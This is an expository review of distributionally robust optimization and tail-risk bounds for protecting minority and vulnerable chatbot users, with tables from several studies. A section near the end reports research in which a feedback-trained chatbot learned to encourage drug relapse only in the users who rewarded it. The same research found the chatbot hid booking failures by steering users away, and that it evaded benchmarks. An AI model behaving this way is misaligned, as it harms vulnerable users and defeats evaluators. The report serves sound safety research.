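users next round = users now × ν(group's average loss) + newcomers.

The retention function ν falls as the loss rises. The developer then trains a new model on whoever is left.

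One of their examples shows why ERM can shrink a group even when the groups start out equal. Half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the answer they want. A fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays, and both groups gain the same number of newcomers. ERM gives the mean answer, 0, so everyone has a loss of 1 and 37% of each group stays. This is a fixed point as long as the groups remain exactly equal.

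Suppose that by chance the first group reaches 51% of users. The mean moves to −0.02, the first group's loss falls to 0.96 and the second's rises to 1.04. After the next round the first group has 51.1%, and its lead at first grows by about 10% a round. Eventually the answer approaches −1. The first group then loses almost no users, while the second has a loss close to 4 and keeps only 2% of its users each round.

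Minimising CVaR at a level below the smaller group's share would keep the answer at 0. Both groups would then retain 37% of their users, and the equal numbers of newcomers would cut any imbalance by almost two thirds each round.

Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a group's share of users stays above a chosen minimum if its loss stays low enough. Suppose 20% of newcomers belong to a minority, every group loses more than 10% of its users each round, and retention equals accuracy. Then the minority stays above 10% of all users if its error rate never exceeds 20%, provided that it starts above 10% and the total number of users starts within a limit set by the model.

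A developer without labels has to rely on the pass/fail bound. At α = 10%, this bound stays below 20% only if the overall error rate is below 2%, and the chi-square ball requires an even lower error rate. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

In the simulation where the minority's accuracy collapsed under ERM but not under DRO, Hashimoto and colleagues used two clusters of points, each with its own rule for the correct label. One straight boundary classifies both clusters well, but the best boundary for either cluster alone is right only half the time on the other. Each cluster gained 1,000 users per round. Under ERM, random differences between the clusters were enough to start the decline. A cluster with 50% accuracy keeps half its users each round and settles at about 2,000 while the other keeps growing, so the minority's share of the data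 shrinks.

The DRO model used η = 0.95, the best threshold for a smallest group of 20%. It was 75% accurate even on a minority of 1%. With an overall error rate of about 20%, the pass/fail bound on the error rate in groups of 20% is about 100%, so it can't explain the result. Training on the tail of the logistic loss worked here without giving a useful guarantee about errors. The settings did not depend on group labels, and the results were similar for any assumed smallest group below one half.

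Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, asked whether repeated robust training converges when people react to each new model. They proved that it does if the robust objective is smooth and strongly convex and the data change little enough when the model changes. The theorem does not establish how well the final model serves each group.

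One test of this used synthetic data, with 80% of cases in group A and 20% in group B. After 30 rounds in which people reacted least to the model, ERM was right on 89% of group A and 54% of group B. DRO raised group B's accuracy to 67% but lowered group A's to 69%, and overall accuracy fell from 83% to 68%. When people reacted more strongly, DRO's accuracy was 72.5% overall and 66% on group B.

### The autocomplete study

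Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with people. They used 366,361 tweets, which earlier research had classified as African-American English or Standard-American English by estimating the writers' demographic group. They trained simple models that predict the next word from the previous one, five with ERM and five with DRO. The share of African-American English in the training data was 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%.

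Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each retyped ten tweets on an on-screen keyboard that suggested words. Fifty workers tested each combination of model and dialect, for 1,000 responses in total. Dialect here means the dialect of the tweets, which could differ from the workers' own. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The second answer stood in for retention, although the workers had no actual choice between continuing to use the system and leaving it.

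Hashimoto and colleagues measured only these survey answers. They describe a live experiment over many rounds as too expensive. Instead, they interpolated between the five dialect mixtures and put the results into their model of users who leave. In the simulated rounds, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decline for the majority.

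The improvement may not have come from a lower loss. Under DRO, the minority was more satisfied than the majority, which Hashimoto and colleagues call counterintuitive. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a difference the training loss does not capture. Also, according to the appendix, satisfaction was measured by a question about happiness with the whole task, but a caption points to a question about the suggestions themselves. The study is stronger evidence that people liked how DRO changed the suggestions than that a lower worst-case loss satisfied them.

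### Outliers look like a minority

By 2021, researchers were applying DRO to larger image and text datasets, with disappointing results. *DORO*, by Zhai and colleagues, traced these results partly to *outliers*, cases that don't fit the general pattern, often because they are mislabeled.

The first experiment used 5,049 training cases from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, with four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. DRO steadily lowered the worst-case loss it was designed to reduce, on both the training and the test data. But its average and worst-group accuracy fluctuated and stayed below ERM's.

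Zhai and colleagues then trained a model with ERM, deleted the 200 training cases with the highest losses, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, DRO became stable and accurate. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM did only slightly worse, but DRO became unstable and inaccurate again.

The flipped labels are more convincing evidence than the deletion of the hardest fifth of the data, which may also remove real people whom the model serves badly. Zhai and colleagues note that the procedure isn't guaranteed to remove only outliers.

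Their remedy, also called DORO, discards a fraction ε of each batch, chosen by the developer, before computing the tail. The discarded cases are those with the highest losses. In the batch of five, an ε of 20% removes the case with a loss of 2.0. CVaR at 50%, applied to the remaining four, then divides the step between the cases at 0.5 and 1.0.

They tested the method on COMPAS, on CelebA (photographs of celebrities, where the model says whether the hair is blond) and on CivilComments (online comments, where it says whether the text is toxic). Worst-group accuracies were:

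| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, though several gains were within the uncertainty of the results. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across passes through the data was 21 points for CVaR, 17 for DORO and 9 for ERM.

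The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Zhai and colleagues prove that every group of mass at least α has an average loss of at most the larger of

3 × (CVaR after discarding) and (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss. For the chatbot with 1,000 conversations, σ is at least 0.22. At α = 5% and ε = 1%, the second quantity is then at least 1.33, which is more than the highest possible loss.

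Discarding cases can also remove the people the method should protect. The smallest group in CelebA made up about 0.8% of the data, and several experiments used an ε of 1%. If that group had the highest losses, DORO could have discarded all of it. The best results came with α at 20% or more, about 25 times that group's share of the data, so the CVaR bound guaranteed almost nothing for it.

Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose α, ε and when to stop training, always picking the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also tried picking the model with the lowest CVaR, with or without DORO, but found no satisfactory rule that worked without labels. A smaller bound therefore did not reliably identify the model that served the groups best.

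### Training twice, and training with labels

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, compared CVaR training with their own method and with *group DRO*, which uses a group label for every training case and minimises the highest average loss among the labelled groups. Group DRO's results indicate roughly how much a method could gain from group labels.

Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a model with ERM for a limited time and lists the training cases that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model that sees those cases many times in every pass through the data. The list is meant to contain cases that break a misleading pattern. In Waterbirds, for example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model may learn to recognise the water and then misclassify waterbirds on land.

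The comparison also included CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In that dataset, words such as "never" often accompany a contradiction. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
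| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closed on average 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, while CVaR closed 21% by the same calculation. CVaR's largest gain was on CelebA, where average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%.

To see why CVaR gained so little, Liu and colleagues looked at which cases it emphasised. Waterbirds on land made up about 1% of the training data and 19% of JTT's list, but only 1% to 10% of CVaR's tail, which changed constantly during training. At times, the tail included only a fifth of the group. On CelebA, the tail had a higher concentration of the worst group, but the best α was so small that the tail included only 13% of its cases.

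Keeping JTT's list fixed seemed to help. When Liu and colleagues updated it every 10 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50. But which members of a group were on the list mattered little, since replacing each one with a random member of the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. JTT therefore seems to work mainly by increasing the weight of whole groups, which CVaR does only while a group's losses stay in the tail.

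Neither method needed group labels for training, but all the results in the table come from settings chosen using those labels. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, CVaR's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA. JTT's fell to 62.5% and 40.6%, so without group labels it lost almost all its advantage over CVaR on Waterbirds. A small number of group labels can be enough, though, since JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images.

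### Why reweighting may change little

Group DRO and ordinary training on rebalanced data are closely related. In the earlier example, 90% of users want −1 and 10% want +1. If the losses are squared, ERM gives −0.8, with a loss of 0.04 for the majority and 3.24 for the minority. Minimising the worse of the two group losses gives 0, with a loss of 1 for everyone. ERM would also give 0 if each minority case counted nine times.

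Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, show that this holds much more generally. At any local minimum of a DRO problem with finitely many groups and differentiable losses, some reweighting of the groups makes the gradient of the average loss zero. If no such weights existed, moving in some direction would lower every group's loss, and therefore the worst loss, so the point could not be a local minimum. They extend the result to infinite families of distributions under further conditions.

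When the loss is convex, a point with zero gradient minimizes it, so ERM on the reweighted data would find the same solution. Without convexity, that point could be a maximum of the reweighted average, and ERM would move away from it. Słowik and Bottou suspect that this rarely happens in very large networks but have no proof. Nobody knows the right weights before solving the problem, and the same is true of the steeper loss in Hu and colleagues' third theorem.

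The weights also depend on how the developer compares the groups. If one group's labels are largely random, its loss stays high whatever the model predicts, and DRO may lower accuracy on the other groups to reduce that loss slightly. Słowik and Bottou suggest subtracting a separate allowance from each group's loss, such as the lowest loss that a model trained only for that group can reach. The developer must know the groups to set these allowances.

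Reweighting can have no effect on the final model when the model is large enough to fit every training case. This happens, for example, in a linear model with more parameters than training cases, trained with squared loss and with all parameters starting at zero. Each training step adds a weighted sum of the cases' feature vectors to the parameters, so the parameters are always a combination of those vectors. Only one such combination fits every case exactly, so training reaches the same solution when the weights change, though by a different path and in a different amount of time.

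If training continues until every case fits, ERM and DRO therefore produce the same model, with the same accuracy on every group. The worst-case loss on the training data is then zero at every α, but this does not measure the loss on new cases. The argument does not hold exactly for deep networks, though many of them can also fit all their training data. Słowik and Bottou conclude that *regularisation* is what matters in that case, meaning the limits a developer puts on the model, such as penalties on large parameters. They cite experiments in which simple rebalancing with regularisation helped the worst group as much as group DRO.

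This may explain much of the value of group labels in Just Train Twice. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, they typically got weaker regularisation and longer training. Both bring a network closer to fitting every case, the point at which reweighting has the least effect.

### Comparisons from 2026

Researchers have recently repeated these tests under more varied conditions. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) compared training objectives on CivilComments, using 16 groups defined by the identity a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. To isolate the effect of the objective, they turned each comment into a fixed list of word-sequence features and trained only a linear classifier.

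| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.891 | 0.022 |
| CVaR | 0.835 | 0.230 |
| Chi-square | 0.798 | 0.247 |
| Group DRO | 0.770 | 0.456 |
| LV-Group | 0.828 | 0.516 |

ERM was wrong on almost every comment in its worst group, as it would be if it labelled nearly everything non-toxic. CVaR's worst-group accuracy was 21 points higher than ERM's but only half that of group DRO. Like group DRO, Chen and colleagues' own method, LV-Group, uses group labels. It excludes unusual comments from training, then minimises a mixture of the worst group's average loss and the highest single loss among the remaining comments. Chen and colleagues chose settings by a minimax rule on validation data, presumably by comparing worst-group results.

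These figures are much lower than Liu and colleagues' because the classifier here is simpler. In their 2021 experiments, plain ERM with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, reached 57.4% on the worst group. That is higher than any objective achieved here, so changing how the model represents text can matter more than changing the weights.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) varies how much the developer knows about the groups. Its method, MARLA, starts with a model trained by ERM and uses training data that was set aside. It gives more weight to cases where the model assigned a low probability to the correct label, and finds the few directions in the model's internal representation along which these cases vary most. It then learns a small correction to the model's outputs using only those directions.

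When the groups were unknown, Gourabathina and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the worst *class*, meaning the answer the model predicted least accurately. When the groups were fully known, they chose settings by worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data for seven datasets. GRACE and MIMIC-IV contain hospital records, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays.

| Dataset | ERM, no knowledge | CVaR, no knowledge | CVaR, full knowledge | MARLA, no knowledge |
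|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3% | 88.7% | 88.9% | 94.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 38.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 60.2% | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 62.9% | 68.7% | 71.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 48.2% | 63.0% | 69.7% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 75.3% |

CVaR did better than ERM on three of the seven datasets when settings were chosen without group labels, and on five when they were chosen with labels. On MIMIC-IV, the choice of settings alone moved CVaR from far below ERM to above it.

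In the partial-knowledge tests, the developer knew one attribute, such as age, while the test groups combined it with another, such as sex. On GRACE, CVaR's worst-group accuracy was 47.5% when age was known and 52.6% when sex was known, far below its result with no group knowledge, so labels for the wrong groups can be worse than no labels. On MIMIC-IV, it was about 76% with either race or gender known. MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy in six of the nine partial-knowledge tests. On CivilComments, even ERM's result differed by 15 points between the no-knowledge and partial-knowledge tests, so results from the two kinds of test are not comparable on that dataset.

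Group DRO does not directly protect a group that the developer leaves out. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always at least one group whose omission has one of two effects. Either it leaves ERM's model among the best for the remaining groups, or it allows a solution that serves the omitted group worse than ERM does. They do not claim that every omitted group suffers.

MARLA's results also support the idea that limits on the model matter as much as the weights on the cases. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the correction use every direction, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert. MARLA also caps each case's weight, which limits the damage from a wrong label. MARLA can't help a group if the original model's representation lacks the information needed to serve it.

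### A lower tail loss with worse rankings

The most direct comparison of tail loss with group outcomes comes from medicine. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models Under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) studies models that rank patients by risk. It scores each model by its C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who dies first. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

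They corrupted the survival times of the training patients with the highest predicted risk, choosing the top 2% for linear models and the top 5% for neural networks. Their own method resembles DORO, since it reduces the influence of possible outliers before concentrating on the tail. It also handles the fact that, in survival analysis, one patient's loss depends on which other patients are still alive and under observation.

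Kim and colleagues used no group labels in training or validation. They chose the settings of the robust methods by the lowest tail loss on validation data and used the labels of four clinical groups only to score the results. On METABRIC, a dataset of breast cancer patients, the neural networks gave these results when the validation tail was the worst 10%:

| Method | Mean loss of the worst 5% of test patients | Worst-group C-index |
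|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 6.56 | 0.508 |
| Outlier-resistant model | 6.30 | 0.545 |
| Chi-square DRO | 5.84 | 0.533 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 5.90 | 0.585 |

DRO had the lowest tail loss but ranked patients in the worst group less well than the outlier-resistant model, which isn't designed to protect subgroups. Kim and colleagues' method had a slightly higher tail loss than DRO but ranked those patients clearly better. With linear models, DRO again had the lowest tail loss (5.83 against 5.84 for Kim and colleagues' method), but its worst-group C-index was lower (0.574 against 0.613).

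One possible reason is that less extreme predictions can lower the tail loss, as with the satellite images. If a model moves all its predicted risks towards the average, the tail loss can fall, but the patients stay in the same order, so the ranking doesn't improve for any group.

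## Do these guarantees protect rare users?

Training on the tail is an unreliable way to help a particular group, but a tail bound can also serve as a standard that a finished system has to meet. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that many services never ask for sensitive demographic information, and that it may be unclear beforehand which groups need protection. A tail bound doesn't require that information, and nobody has to choose the groups in advance. It also covers people whose disadvantages combine, as in the earlier example of age and region.

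A regulator could write such a standard in one line, for example that no group of at least 1% of users may have a failure rate above 2%. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that people outside the field can understand such a statement. Users the regulator never thought of could rely on the standard too.

### The Rawlsian argument and its critics

Hashimoto and colleagues treat accuracy as a resource to distribute among users. Rawls's difference principle favours the distribution that is best for the worst-off group. Rawls thought this was fair and also stable, because minorities would have reason to accept and uphold it. The stability claim fits a product that people can stop using, since a badly served group can withdraw its consent by leaving.

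Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal inherits the objections to Rawls, and they leave the debate open. One objection, which they credit to Altham (1973), is that the worst-off group is an abstraction rather than a demographic group or an individual. This is true of CVaR. The worst 1% of conversations might include a mistranslated recipe and a wrong tax calculation, from users who have nothing in common, and the next version of the model would have a different worst 1%. Such a collection cannot consent to anything, and its members are not necessarily badly off in Rawls's sense, which concerns people's prospects in life, because they are in the tail only for being the users the system serves worst.

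The objection matters less for a bound than for training. A bound that holds for the abstract group also holds for every real group of that size, so the abstraction makes the bound looser but not wrong. Training on the abstract group, however, can lead the developer to focus on the wrong people.

A second objection, from Mueller and colleagues (1974), is that the principle is extremely risk-averse. Suppose the worst 1% of users have a loss of 0.80 and everyone else has 0.10. A change that lowers the worst group's loss to 0.79 and raises everyone else's to 0.15 improves the CVaR at 1%, even though the average loss rises by almost half. The objection is weaker if the developer sets a ceiling on CVaR, because once the system is under the ceiling, the developer can go back to improving the average.

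Harsanyi (1975) defended a utilitarian alternative with diminishing returns. A utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, so if an improvement is worth more to someone who is badly off, the sum favours that person without giving them absolute priority. In the earlier example, where the majority want the answer −1 and the minority want +1, diminishing returns mean that harm grows faster than the distance from the answer a user wants, for instance as its square or fourth power.

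| What the developer minimises | Answer, minority of 10% | Minority's distance | Answer, minority of 0.1% | Minority's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Average squared distance | −0.8 | 1.8 | −0.998 | 1.998 |
| Average fourth power | −0.35 | 1.35 | −0.82 | 1.82 |
| Distance for the worst-off group | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CVaR of distance at 1% | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

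For a minority of 10%, the utilitarian answer moves towards the Rawlsian one as harm gets steeper. For a minority of 0.1%, it hardly moves, because so many majority users each gain a little. CVaR at 1% does no better for this minority. Nine tenths of the tail would be majority users, so the lowest CVaR comes from giving the majority exactly what they want. The Rawlsian argument therefore supports a tail bound only if the tail fraction α is no larger than the groups it should protect.

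### How many people are in 1%?

OpenAI had reached more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Among a billion users, 1% is 10 million people and 0.1% is a million. The 20% level that Li and colleagues use as an illustration would be 200 million.

The best-known figures on users in distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates them as shares of weekly ChatGPT users. Two later works count conversations instead of users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 620,699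 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection.

The pass/fail bound is p/α, so guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% in each of these groups requires an overall failure rate of at most 0.01 times the group's share.

| Group | Source | Share | Highest overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI | 0.07% of weekly users | 1 in 143,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI | 0.15% of weekly users | 1 in 67,000 |
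| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI | 0.15% of weekly users | 1 in 67,000 |
| Users in severe difficulty, such as an acute crisis | Sharma and colleagues | 1 in 300 conversations | 1 in 30,000 |
| Real people seeking help with a psychological problem | McBain and colleagues | 0.21% of conversations | 1 in 48,000 |
| Any mental health content | McBain and colleagues | 4.9% of conversations | 1 in 2,000 |

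A standard set at α = 1% is too coarse for every group in the table except the last. A chatbot that fails 1 user in 10,000, or 100,000 out of a billion, just meets a 1% failure limit at that level. If all its failures fell on users with signs of suicidal planning, it would fail 6.7% of them. If they all fell on users with signs of psychosis or mania, it would fail 14% of that group.

Sharma and colleagues also give a real failure rate to put into the formula. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of conversations, where Claude, for example, confirmed a delusional belief or gave the user fabricated information. This figure alone shows only that the failure rate is at most 7.6% in groups that make up 1% of conversations and at most 23% in groups as small as the severely vulnerable one. Sharma and colleagues did find, though, that problems of this kind became more common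 as users' vulnerability increased. They calculate that 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

The right α depends on who counts as a member. McBain and colleagues' two definitions give shares that differ 23-fold, and even the larger share, 4.9%, may consist mostly of errors. Their classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of unrelated conversations in a validation sample, which could by itself account for the whole share. OpenAI warns that its own estimates may change materially, because small measurement differences matter when a condition is so rare. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot users with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems, still relied on OpenAI's 0.15% figure in November 2026.

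Emotional use of AI is far more common than use during a crisis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites estimates that 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes each week and that 2.9% of Claude conversations involve emotional support, advice or companionship. A bound at α = 1% would cover groups of that size but would guarantee little for the much smaller number of people in danger.

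Choosing a smaller α to cover a rare group requires far more tests than testing that group directly. For the 0.15% group, showing that a chatbot meets the limit of 1 in 67,000 takes about 200,000 tests without a failure, compared with about 300 for a developer who can test the group directly. But public tests contain few such cases. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that 73 queries in a large set of health benchmarks, 0.39% of the total, mentioned suicidal thoughts, and only nine of these were in the newer conversational benchmarks. A chatbot that passed all nine could still have a failure rate as high as 28% on such queries, at 95% confidence.

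Companies can run larger tests. In October 2025, OpenAI scored its new version of GPT-5 at 91% on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so the remaining 9% does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. For ordinary use, it reported a 65% reduction in unsatisfactory responses but did not give the rate before or after, so an outsider cannot calculate a bound.

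### Users or conversations?

OpenAI also published shares of messages, which are much smaller than the shares of users. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages, compared with 0.07% of weekly users. To keep failures at or below 1% in those messages, a developer who samples messages would need an overall failure rate of at most 1 in a million.

This gap does not show that these users are less active, because OpenAI counts someone as showing signs if any appear during the week, even if most of that person's messages are about something else. But a difference in activity would have a similar effect. A group that makes up 1% of users and is a tenth as active as everyone else produces only about 0.1% of conversations, so a conversation-level bound at α = 1% does not cover it. A chatbot that fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations meets a 1% limit on failures at that level but could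 still fail in 10% of this group's conversations.

Limited evidence suggests that people at risk are often more active than other users. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports a survey of patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. Among those who used chatbots least often for mental health, 38% had turned to one in a personal crisis, compared with 70% of weekly users and 85% of daily users. However, frequent users also have more chances to be using a chatbot when a crisis comes. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm, of which 23% described intensive use and 13% compulsive use, but it has no comparison group of unharmed users.

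A conversation-level bound covers a group more easily when its members are heavy users. If 0.1% of users are ten times as active as the rest, they produce about 1% of conversations. But each of them also faces the risk ten times as often. If failures are independent and occur at a rate of q per conversation, the chance of at least one failure in n conversations is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Conversations per person | Failure rate of 1 in 10,000 | Failure rate of 1% |
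|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 365 (one a day for a year) | 3.6% | 97% |
| 3,650 (ten a day for a year) | 31% | Almost 100% |

A group can therefore meet a 1% limit per conversation while most of its members experience a failure within a few months. The risk also grows as people use the system more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations, someone who goes from ten conversations a day to fifteen raises their chance of at least one failure in a year from 31% to 42%.

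In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent. A chatbot that mishandles someone's delusion once will probably mishandle it again, so fewer people experience failures than the table suggests, but each affected person experiences more of them.

A developer can respond by sampling users instead of conversations and giving each user a loss of 1 if anything went seriously wrong during the year. The bound then applies to people, and someone who visits once a month counts as much as someone who visits every hour. But this makes the requirement far stricter. The earlier target, a failure rate of at most 1% in every group that makes up 0.1% of users, now allows only 1 user in 100,000 to have a serious failure in a year. If everyone has ten conversations a day, the failure rate per conversation can be at most 1 in 365 million.

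Checking this would take about 300,000 clean user-years. The developer would also have to link each person's conversations over time, which creates a privacy problem. Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations because of privacy restrictions, and could not follow what happened to users afterwards.

A cheaper option is to give each user the average loss of their conversations. One disaster among a thousand good conversations then almost disappears.

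### Severe harm inside an acceptable average

Averaging over the members of a group can hide harm in the same way. As with the erratic and patchy chatbots, a 1% failure rate for a group may mean that every member faces a small risk or that the system always fails one member in 100.

A different kind of standard limits how many people may suffer severe harm, whatever happens to the average. The two standards can disagree in both directions. Suppose a loss of 1.0 means severe harm, and compare three systems that differ only in how they treat the worst-served 1% of people:

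| System | Losses in the worst 1% | Mean of the worst 1% | People severely harmed, per billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 for everyone | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 for one in ten, 0.1 for the others | 0.19 | 1 million |
| C | 0.9 for everyone | 0.90 | 0 |

Systems A and B meet a limit of 0.2 on the tail mean, while systems A and C meet a limit on severe harm. Only system A meets both, although B has the lowest tail mean of the three.

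The tail mean does place some limit on severe harm. Let h be the fraction of people whose loss is at least s. If h is below α, the earlier formula for groups smaller than α gives

h ≤ α × CVaR_α / s.

With a CVaR of 0.2 at α = 1%, up to 0.2% of users could have a loss of 1.0, which is 2 million people out of a billion.

Raising the score for severe harm tightens this limit. If severe harm counts as 100 instead of 1, the same CVaR of 0.2 allows at most 20,000 severe cases per billion users. System B's tail mean rises to about 10, so it fails. But the higher score also widens the range of possible losses, which means more testing. Showing that the CVaR at 1% is below 0.2 takes about 1,500 tests with no loss at all if the maximum loss is 1, and 150,000 if it is 100. Someone also has to justify the choice of 100, and at any finite score, enough small improvements elsewhere in the tail can still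 offset one more severe case.

The main attraction of a direct limit on severe harm is that it allows no such exchange. But no amount of testing can show that the number of severely harmed people is zero. Even if 300,000 users were tested without a severe case, the rate could still be 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 people among a billion. A regulator who prohibits all severe harm still has to decide how much evidence to accept.

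### Harm that users welcome

A tail bound can only limit harm that the loss measures. The easiest loss to obtain for a chatbot comes from its users' ratings, with a thumbs-up counted as 0 and a thumbs-down as 1. Some people give a thumbs-up to responses that harm them, so their loss is 0.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on such ratings, with another model playing the users. In one task, users talked to a therapy chatbot about urges such as returning to drug use. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge. After several rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and treated everyone else appropriately. It distinguished the 2% by background details about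 their character, even when those details did not describe them as gullible.

If the loss were based on approval, the harmed users would never enter the tail, however small α was. Training on the tail could make matters worse, because it would give extra weight to susceptible users who had received honest advice and disliked it. If the loss measured harm instead, and the chatbot harmed all of the 2%, its average loss would be only 0.02, but its CVaR at 2% would be 1.0.

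Williams and colleagues tested the model on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and it scored the same as before training. The benchmarks lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern among real users. They examined more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had chosen to rate, looking for responses that could distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of these got a thumbs-up more often than average.

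Ratings reflected harm that users recognised. People who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave fewer thumbs-up than average, but people whose transcripts showed they had adopted a false belief gave more. These ratings cannot show how the same people would have rated a better response, but they suggest that approval is least informative about harm the user hasn't noticed.

Complaints have the same weakness. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 22% of people who reported their own experience described a loss of insight, meaning they no longer recognised that their beliefs might be mistaken. Among reports about someone else, 60% described it. People who have lost insight are unlikely to complain while the delusion lasts, so a company that relies on complaints will hear mostly from those who have kept or regained it.

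The remedy is to have someone other than the user grade the conversation. This is expensive, and the graders also make mistakes. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the harm often decreased. But in a task where a booking tool had failed, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of making one, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce harm in the therapy task but improved the benchmark scores.

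Human experts often disagree about the difficult cases. The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. In Sharma and colleagues' study, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but one level separates moderate from severe. Grading errors are divided by α, so a grader who overlooks harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations could leave the true failure rate of a 0.15% group 6.7 percentage points above the reported bound.

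## Do these guarantees cover rare and new contexts?

Users in a mental health crisis are rare, but they already appear in a chatbot's traffic, so a tail bound with a small enough α covers them. No choice of α covers a context that the base distribution P cannot produce. For example, if nobody in the test population could upload a photograph, there are no photographs in the worst 1% of cases or in the worst millionth.

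### Contexts with no probability under P

If a subgroup with distribution Q makes up at least a fraction α of a population with distribution P, then Q(A) ≤ P(A)/α for any set A of cases. So if P(A) is zero, Q(A) is zero too, a condition called *absolute continuity*. Duchi and Namkoong include this condition in their definition of worst-case risk, so it holds for every divergence and every radius. As α falls to zero, the infinite-order Rényi ball that contains the subgroups of mass α grows without limit, but every distribution in it still assigns zero probability to any set of cases that has zero probability under P.

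For contexts that are rare but possible, coverage depends on the choice of divergence. Suppose a context will make up 1% of future conversations, while all others keep their relative proportions. At α = 1%, the subgroup bound covers this change only if the context already made up at least 1 in 10,000 conversations. The minimum share is about 1 in a million for the corresponding chi-square ball and about 10^(−202) for the KL ball.

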